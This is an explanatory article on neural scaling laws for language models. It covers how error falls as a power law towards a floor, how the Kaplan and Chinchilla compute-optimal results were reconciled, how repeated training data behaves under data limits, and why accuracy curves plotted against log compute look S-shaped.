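# Scaling laws for error, and how S-shaped accuracy curves relate to them

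## What does it mean for error to fall as a power law towards a floor?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to bring the program's outputs closer to a set of examples. When researchers train the same kind of network at many sizes, they find that error falls smoothly as size increases, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A power law that levels off above zero usually fits these measurements well. Developers use such fits to predict roughly how a large model will perform, because training one costs so much that they can usually do it only once. Scores on exams and similar tests, plotted against the logarithm of the same resources, often form an S-shaped curve instead.

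### Loss, error rate and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text "She poured herself a cup of", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose, for simplicity, that it assigns 0.8 to "tea", 0.2 to "coffee" and zero to everything else. If the next token is "tea", the loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If it is "coffee", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as here, and in bits when it has base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

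The loss of a model is the average of these numbers over many tokens of text that it did not see in training. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a large open model on 925 short stories from Reddit. That is a perplexity of about 13, so the model's uncertainty was on average the same as in a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

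The error rate is the share of test questions that a model answers wrongly, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Error rate is a cruder measure than loss. A model that must choose one word will pick "tea" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.8 or 0.51, so the loss can change a lot while the error rate stays the same.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND by counting operations. Running one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, for a total of about 6N per token.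 The count leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model has in view. This work is small only when the network is wide enough relative to that length.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the rule closely matched an itemised count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The paper's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6 × 10^23 operations.

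### The formula and its straight line

The basic formula is

L(C) = E + a C^(−b)

where L is the loss. E is the floor, the value that the curve approaches but never passes. The number a is the prefactor and b is the exponent. The second term, a C^(−b), is the reducible error, the part that more compute can still remove. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that this form fitted models of images, video and mathematics problems, with parameters or compute as the resource. For language, Kaplan and colleagues had used a pure power law with E set to zero, while noting that the trend would have to flatten before the loss got there.

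Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the floor, the second term comes from the model's limited number of parameters N, and the third comes from its limited number of training tokens D. If compute is divided between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, the last two terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The formula then reduces to the basic law, with an exponent for compute of αβ/(α+β), or about 0.15 with their fitted values.

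A logarithmic axis gives the same distance to every tenfold increase. Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log a − b log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. The prefactor sets the height of the line and the exponent sets its tilt. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a study by the Chinese company Baidu with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis, found that better network designs shifted the line down without tilting it. The numerical value of a means little by itself, since it changes with the units of compute and with the way the text is cut into tokens.

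Without the subtraction there is no straight line, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into two pieces. The slope of the raw loss on log-log axes is −b(L − E)/L, the exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. Far above the floor that share is close to one and the raw curve looks straight. Near the floor the share goes to zero and the curve goes flat, although the reducible error is still falling at exactly the old rate. An invented case with E = 1.70, b = 0.15 and a reducible error of 1.00 at the start makes this concrete:

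| Compute, relative to start | Reducible error | Raw loss | Fall in raw loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 10.8% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 1.88 | 3.8% |

The reducible error falls by 29% at every step. The raw loss falls by less each time, so someone who looked only at the raw loss column might conclude that scaling was becoming less effective.

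It is just as easy to mistake a curve with a floor for a pure power law. At the top of the table the raw curve has a slope of about −0.056, so over a short range it could pass for a power law with an exponent near 0.05 and no floor. Something similar happened with the published laws for language. A forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, plots the Kaplan formula (exponent 0.05, no floor) and the Chinchilla formula (exponents near 0.15, floor 1.69) on one graph. At 10^20 operations they give 2.64 and 2.61 nats respectively, and at 10^22 they give 2.10 and 2.14. At 10^24, a little beyond Chinchilla's own budget, they give 1.66 and 1.91, and at 10^30 they give 0.83 and 1.72. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so the close match at the lower end is partly luck. Still, the floor is hard to detect in the range where both formulas fit, even though it almost entirely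 determines the result far outside that range. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the functional form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

### What an exponent costs

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−b). If b = 0.05, that factor is 0.89, so ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, which here is 2^20, or about a million. If b = 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29%, and halving takes about 100 times the compute. Tripling the exponent therefore reduces the compute needed to halve the reducible error by a factor of about ten thousand. Older theory often gave an exponent of 0.5 for growth in the amount of training data, which means four times the data would halve the reducible error.

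These percentages apply to the reducible error, not the total loss. If half of the loss is reducible, the 11% reduction lowers the total loss by only about 5.5%. The two percentages are the same only when the law has no floor. In an example of such a law from Kaplan and colleagues, the exponent for parameters is 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the whole loss by 0.95.

Small exponents also make it very valuable to lower the prefactor. A better design that lowers it by 10% reduces error as much as using about twice the compute when b = 0.15, and about eight times the compute when b = 0.05.

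A small fall in loss near the floor may still matter in practice. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image-generating models to classify images. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the generative loss was levelling off towards its floor. Most of the remaining generative loss was noise that no model could learn, but the small reducible part apparently still held useful information.

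### Entropy, faulty questions and chance

In the cup example, if real text continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, the model that assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92 nats. A perfect model would assign 0.5 to each and still have a loss of 0.69, the entropy of the next word, because nothing in the sentence reveals which drink is coming. The remaining 0.22 (the figures are rounded) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For any model and any text, loss is exactly entropy plus divergence, and a better model can reduce only the divergence.

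E is therefore usually interpreted as the entropy of text, as Henighan and colleagues proposed and Hoffmann and colleagues accepted. This assumes that an unlimited transformer (the standard design of language model) with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. If it would not, the fitted floor lies above the entropy. A constant in a fit also doesn't prove that a real limit exists. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports scaling laws for networks that compress and rebuild the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network of this kind can rebuild its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, yet the fit was substantially worse without one.

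The entropy of text also depends on the kind of text and the length of context, so a floor estimated in one setting does not carry over to another. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of printed English and estimated its entropy at roughly 1 bit per character, against 4.8 bits for random letters and spaces. He took the value to level off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeats the experiment with language models instead of people. On web text, the loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters of context, while on poems it seemed to level off.

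*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a working estimate of 0.593 bits per byte for the floor (a byte is about one character of English), extrapolated from released models with 512 bytes of context. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If that floor is right, only about 7% of its loss is reducible. Another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.682, which is 7% worse in raw loss but twice as far from the floor. These comparisons are sensitive to the estimate, since a slightly lower floor would make the reducible share much larger and the two models' distances from the floor less different in relative terms.

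Uncertainty about the next token doesn't limit how many questions a model can get right. There are countless ways to write a working program, so even a perfect predictor is uncertain about a program's next token, but every one of those programs can pass the test. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this point and divides the remaining uncertainty into two kinds. The first would vanish if the model had more context, such as a missing fact or a clearer specification. The second would remain, because the right answer depends on taste. Proofs and fully specified programs have neither kind, so their error rate has no floor, however high the entropy of the text.

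In practice, the floor on error rates comes largely from flaws in the tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, list ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading, and cite an estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. The answer to one GSM8K question depends on how the phrase "twice the cost" is read. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 107 of 134 models, including all the strongest reasoning models, chose the more natural reading, which is wrong according to the answer key. More compute will not remove this kind of error. When models score near the ceiling, such questions can determine their ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second from the top afterwards.

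Other tests look worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an estimate that 36% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, contain errors, and found a much higher share in its own check of the full validation set. These shares are only a rough guide to the floor, because a model may still answer a flawed item correctly if, for example, the question is clumsily worded but the answer is recognisable.

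A model starts at chance level, at the opposite end of the curve from the floor. An untrained language model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size that Kaplan and colleagues used, has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. Guessing gets 25% of four-choice questions right, and almost none of the questions that call for a written number. Hestness and colleagues found that networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes stayed at about chance level when they had fewer than about 25 training images per class, with a loss around 6.9 nats or above and an error rate near 99.9%. The power law began only with more data than that.

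The basic formula has no chance level. As C shrinks towards zero, a C^(−b) grows without limit, but a real model that has learned nothing does only about as badly as guessing. The formula therefore doesn't describe the left-hand end of the curve, which can be long for test scores. On a four-choice test where one question in twenty is marked with the wrong answer, accuracy can move between 25% and about 95%, and the curve is flat at each end.

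## What have experiments found when data, parameters and compute are increased?

The earliest large measurements varied the amount of training data. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues studied German-to-English translation, language modelling, photograph classification and speech transcription. They shuffled each training set and split it into shards. The smallest shard typically held about 0.1% of the examples, and each later shard was about twice the size of the one before, so the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each shard, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error, and they scored every model on the same held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

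Error fell as a power law of the amount of data on all four tasks, but the exponents were very different:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | Loss | 0.066 |
| Language modelling, by character | Loss | 0.094 |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.30 |
| Photographs | Share classified wrongly | 0.31 |
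| Photographs | Loss | 0.35 |
| Photographs | Right class not among the top five guesses | 0.49 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.07 to 0.35 for the exponents, which excludes the top-five measure. The three rows for photographs come from the same networks and the same images, so an exponent depends on both the task and how it is scored. Because the exponents differ, ten times as much data reduces the loss of a word-level language model by about 14%, but errors on photographs by about half.

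The researchers saw no sign of an error floor on any of the real tasks and fitted pure power laws to the best models, so the language exponents probably understate how fast the reducible error fell.

A model of fixed size eventually levelled off as data increased. On speech, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The long straight lines appeared only when the researchers enlarged the model along with the data. Any law for data alone therefore assumes a big enough model, and any law for parameters alone assumes enough data.

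### Three separate laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured all three resources for transformers trained on web text. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found one law for each resource, valid when the other two are not holding the model back:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

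N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20%, and ten times the compute by 11%. Compute has the smallest exponent because ten times the compute is not enough to increase both parameters and tokens tenfold. The trends held over about six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also found that, as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. That advice influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other developers followed,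 and by early 2022 the largest such model had 530 billion parameters, with a training set still about the size of GPT-3's.

### One law for parameters and data

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

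In the first, they trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. For any amount of compute they could then look up which run had the lowest loss at that point. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget does badly because it lacks capacity, and one that is too large does badly because it sees too little text, so the losses form a valley when plotted against model size. They fitted a parabola to each valley and read off the bottom. In the third, they fitted the joint law to the final losses of all the runs and obtained

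L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The three methods estimate that the best model size grows with compute, C, to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all well below 0.73. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens should each increase about threefold.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this by training a large model, Chinchilla, and comparing it with Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that their lab, DeepMind, had already trained. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It had a lower loss on every part of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the comparison of losses may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, since a model trained on more text is more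 likely to have been trained on parts of the test. They made only one comparison at that scale. In a smaller one, at 10^21 operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters also beat one with 4.7 billion, which is roughly the size that Kaplan's law gives for that budget.

### From the joint law to a law for compute

The joint law has two resources in it and the basic law has one. To get from one to the other, take the rule C = 6ND and assume that the developer always divides the budget in the best way. For a fixed C, choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the joint law gives

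L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiply through by N, and write D for C/(6N) again. The condition becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

So at the best division the two reducible terms stand in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives

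N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Now put these back into the loss. The parameter term A/N^α falls as C to the power −α × β/(α+β), and the data term B/D^β falls as C to the power −β × α/(α+β), which is the same number. Their sum is

L − E = (1 + α/β) A G^(−α) (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

This is the basic law, with exponent b = αβ/(α+β), or equivalently 1/b = 1/α + 1/β. The second form shows that b is smaller than both α and β. When α and β are equal, b is half of either one.

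To work this with numbers it helps to have more digits than the published formula shows. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Then b = 0.155, and ten times the compute buys 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens and a 30% reduction in reducible loss. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the best model has 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with the two models that DeepMind actually trained, using losses calculated from the formula:

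| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.274 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 |
| Best by the formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.225 |

Four fifths of Gopher's reducible loss came from training on too little text. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and data could have matched Gopher with about a third of the compute. However, loss changes very little near the optimal model size. The models with 70 and 40 billion parameters differ by only 0.002 nats, so the optimum is hard to locate precisely from measured losses.

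That flatness matters for the study's best-known result, the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The first two methods give this ratio, but the fitted formula gives about 59 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. Part of the disagreement came from the fit itself. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, revised the formula's constants. With the revised constants, the same calculation gives 72 billion parameters and about 18 tokens per parameter, and the exponent for compute becomes 0.178.

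*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users also care about the cost of running the model, which grows with its size. With the revised constants, a model a quarter of the best size, trained on four times the tokens, has a loss only 0.02 nats higher. A model of the best size could have reached that same loss with about half the training compute, but the smaller model costs roughly a quarter as much to run per token it produces, so many developers deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

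### Why the two laws disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 give models of very different sizes at large compute budgets, and developers had spent large sums over two years following 0.73, the wrong one. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the error came from how Kaplan's team had handled the learning rate, the size of the adjustment made at each training step. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the end of the run, and the last part of that decline noticeably lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, which could have made extra data seem less valuable than it was.

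Two later studies found that this explanation, though plausible, was mostly wrong. Pearce and Song pointed instead to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of both N and C because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters, it is half the total. Leaving it out therefore reduces the parameter count of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

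To see whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then analysed them without counting embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the revised ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. The same correction largely explains the different exponents for loss. When Hoffmann's formula is restricted to small models and fitted without embeddings or a floor, it gives about 0.07 rather than 0.155, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's team measured before adjusting for batch size.

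Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

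| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned for each size, no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by the embeddings or the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train past their best stopping point to complete it. They also took too few steps, because the batches (the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model) were too large for them.

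Matching the decline of the learning rate to each run, the fix Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last row agrees with their result even though it uses a constant learning rate after warm-up. A declining rate lowered the loss, but for large and small models alike, so it hardly changed the best way to divide the budget.

The two reconciliations differ on how much of the gap comes from the way parameters were counted. In Pearce and Song's simulation, counting explains the whole gap. In the other study's experiments, it explains 40 to 50%, and warm-up and tuning explain most of the rest. The experiments are better evidence here because the simulation could not include training faults that its formula did not describe. Both studies support an exponent near 0.5. Both also found that the errors affected small models more than large ones, which makes them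 especially likely to mislead anyone who fits a curve to small models and extends it.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper did not match the network dimensions listed beside them. The reported counts differed from those given by a standard formula by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

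They then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the constant A and the level of the best ratio, but not the exponents. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did much more harm. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to change with compute. A fixed number is a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one, so it changes the slope of the line. Omitting an embedding table is almost exactly this kind of error.

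### Network design and choice of text

The measurements so far mostly describe transformers, but the shape of the curve does not depend on that architecture. Hestness and colleagues trained their language models before transformers were in common use. They compared LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, with a differently structured recurrent network, and the exponents agreed to within about 1%. Making the LSTMs deeper raised the loss by about 1.5% at every size of training set, and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) lowered the loss of the character models by about 5%. Both changes left the slope almost the same.

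A transformer's proportions have little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. Other design changes can do more than shift the loss by a constant amount. In the same study, LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more context to use. Tuning can also change the slope of the curve. When Porian and colleagues corrected the warm-up and batch sizes, loss fell a lot for small models but only slightly for large ones, which made the curve flatter. Part of the apparent benefit of scale had come from training the small models poorly.

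The choice of training text has a different kind of effect, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found a neat way to isolate it. They took over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and plotted each one's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or on the correct answers to test questions. The points from one training set-up fall on a smooth curve,

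L₂ = K (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the floors on the two texts and K and κ are fitted constants. This is a loss-to-loss law, with no compute in it at all. The team then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve, and a new tokeniser usually had a minor one. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text through a running summary and works quite differently, hardly moved it. Replacing the training text moved it a great deal.

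Network design still matters, because two designs can lie on the same loss-to-loss curve while one needs far more compute to reach a given point on it. The team found that models trained on the same text, with equal loss on that text, also have nearly equal loss elsewhere. A developer can therefore choose a design for its efficiency, but must choose the data with the final use in mind. The team trained fairly small models for the study, at about 420 million parameters, but also included larger published ones.

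Pruning the data can also shift the curve. Models trained on The Pile fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a version with the duplicates removed. It would be more valuable to know whether better selection can also raise the exponent, because even a small increase would save a lot. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, and thought that filtering or augmenting the data was more promising than designing new networks. The kind of text does not seem to have much effect on how best to divide the compute budget between model size and data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on other datasets, the best model size grew as C^0.50 for web pages and C^0.53 for computer code.

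### When fresh text runs out

All the laws above assume that the model sees each piece of text about once. Compute has been growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train for several epochs, or passes over the same data. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for about four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh text, that gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 epochs, and that gains end at about 40.

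They described this by replacing D in the joint law with a smaller, effective amount of data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs, then

effective D = U [1 + r (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))]

where r is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost in full, later ones count for less and less, and the total can never exceed U(1 + r). In this formula a further epoch may be useless, but it can never do damage. (The full version also discounts parameters when the model is too large for its data.)

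Real models can get worse, because they start to memorise the particular text instead of learning what it has in common with other text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They found that it was better to count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty:

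L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P (R − 1) N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. This version, whose only new constant is P, fitted both their runs and the runs Muennighoff's team had published much better than effective data did. A longer version with four new constants fitted even better.

The team then put three laws to a practical test. For a given amount of text and compute, they worked out the best model size and number of epochs under each law and trained that model. With 500 million unique tokens, the results were:

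| Compute | Law used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Hoffmann's joint law | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Hoffmann's joint law | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

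Under the first two laws, doubling the compute raised perplexity, meaning the models got worse. When the law included the penalty, the extra compute went into a much larger model that saw the text only three times, and perplexity fell.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition more directly. For each model size they had a curve of loss against fresh data, so they could look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as a repeated run. A token in a second epoch turned out to be worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to one half at

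R ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

epochs. This is four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models trained on 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which an effective-data law cannot reproduce.

The extra loss from repeating text, compared with training on fresh text at equal compute, depended on nearly the same combination of quantities as the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. It was about 0.02 z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of passes over the text, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, four passes over the same text means 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, which is easy to overlook. With 16 passes, z is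 12 and the extra loss is nearly 0.3 bits per byte, which is very large.

The same formula explains why some earlier studies found that large models tolerate less repetition than small ones, while others did not. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to four at every size. With a fixed amount of unique text, a larger model tolerates less repetition because it has less text per parameter, not because it is inherently worse at reusing text.

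When the supply of text is fixed, adding compute therefore stops reducing loss while it is still well above the floor for fresh data. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong calculate that loss is lowest with 164 million parameters and about five epochs, and that any further compute raises it within the range they tested. In the table above, a model with 2.2 billion parameters did best on the same number of tokens. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that model saw less than one token per parameter, well outside the range Chai and Xiong covered, and the two teams trained differently. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced the penalty constant P by about 70%.

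The point at which repeating data stops helping depends on the training method, and researchers are still finding ways to shift it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested random masking of the input, an idea borrowed from another type of language model. They estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also argue that the joint law has the wrong form for repeated data, because it treats the effects of parameters and data as separate terms to be added, although the two interact.

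The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model the same portion of text many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, could raise the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, even with the same number of parameters, tokens and epochs. Loss on computer code, which is more predictable than prose, was lowest after about three epochs, compared with four for web text.

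## Why does the same curve look straight on one plot and S-shaped on another?

The basic law gives error as a floor plus a term that shrinks as compute grows. If the error rate on a test follows this law, accuracy must follow

accuracy = K − a C^(−b)

where K is the ceiling, or one minus the floor. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this curve has no S in it. Write u for ln C, so that C^(−b) becomes e^(−bu). The slope of accuracy is then ab e^(−bu), which is always positive and always shrinking, so the curve bends downwards along its whole length. Each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points than the one before: 32% as many if b = 0.5, and 89% as many if b = 0.05.

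At low compute, the formula gives impossible accuracies. Suppose the ceiling is 95%, a = 0.70 and b = 0.5, with compute measured in units that put accuracy at 25% when C = 1. The formula then gives 73% at C = 10, 88% at C = 100 and 93% at C = 1,000, but −126% at C = 0.1. The real curve levels off at chance, which is 25% on a four-choice test. A smooth curve that rises between two flat ends has to get steeper and then less steep. The inflection is the point where it stops getting steeper, and it exists only because of the lower plateau.

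Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, demonstrated the problem on a task with a known error floor. They scattered points over a sphere in 100 dimensions, split them into two classes with a flat cut through the centre, and gave each point a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. Guessing therefore has an error rate of 50%, and no classifier can get below 20%. As they added training examples, a simple classifier at first did little better than guessing. It then improved quickly, but its reducible error didn't follow a power law until a third and final stage. A fitted power law with a floor was accurate only if they excluded all the data from before that stage.

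### Adding chance level to the formula

Their remedy was to write the error rate as a weighted average of its two extremes, the chance level ε₀ and the floor ε∞:

ε = [γ/(1 + γ)] ε₀ + [1/(1 + γ)] ε∞

The quantity γ has to be huge when the resource x is small, so that error sits at chance level, and it has to vanish when x is large. The simplest choice is a power law, γ = βx^c, with β positive and c negative. In the notation of the basic law, c is −b. Substituting this and rearranging gives

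(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε) = βx^c

The numerator is the reducible error, which is also the distance still to go. The denominator is the distance already covered since chance level. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then added one more constant, α, to make the formula flexible enough to include the older law:

(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c

(This α has nothing to do with the exponent for parameters in the joint law.) If α = 0, the denominator is one, and what remains is the power law with a floor. If α = 1, the formula goes back to the simple ratio, which can be solved for accuracy:

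accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance)/(1 + (M/x)^b)

This is a logistic curve in log x with steepness b. Its midpoint is at x = M = β^(1/b), the amount of the resource at which accuracy is halfway between chance and ceiling.

The same equation, solved for reducible error instead, is

ε − ε∞ = (ε₀ − ε∞) γ/(1 + γ), with γ = (M/x)^b

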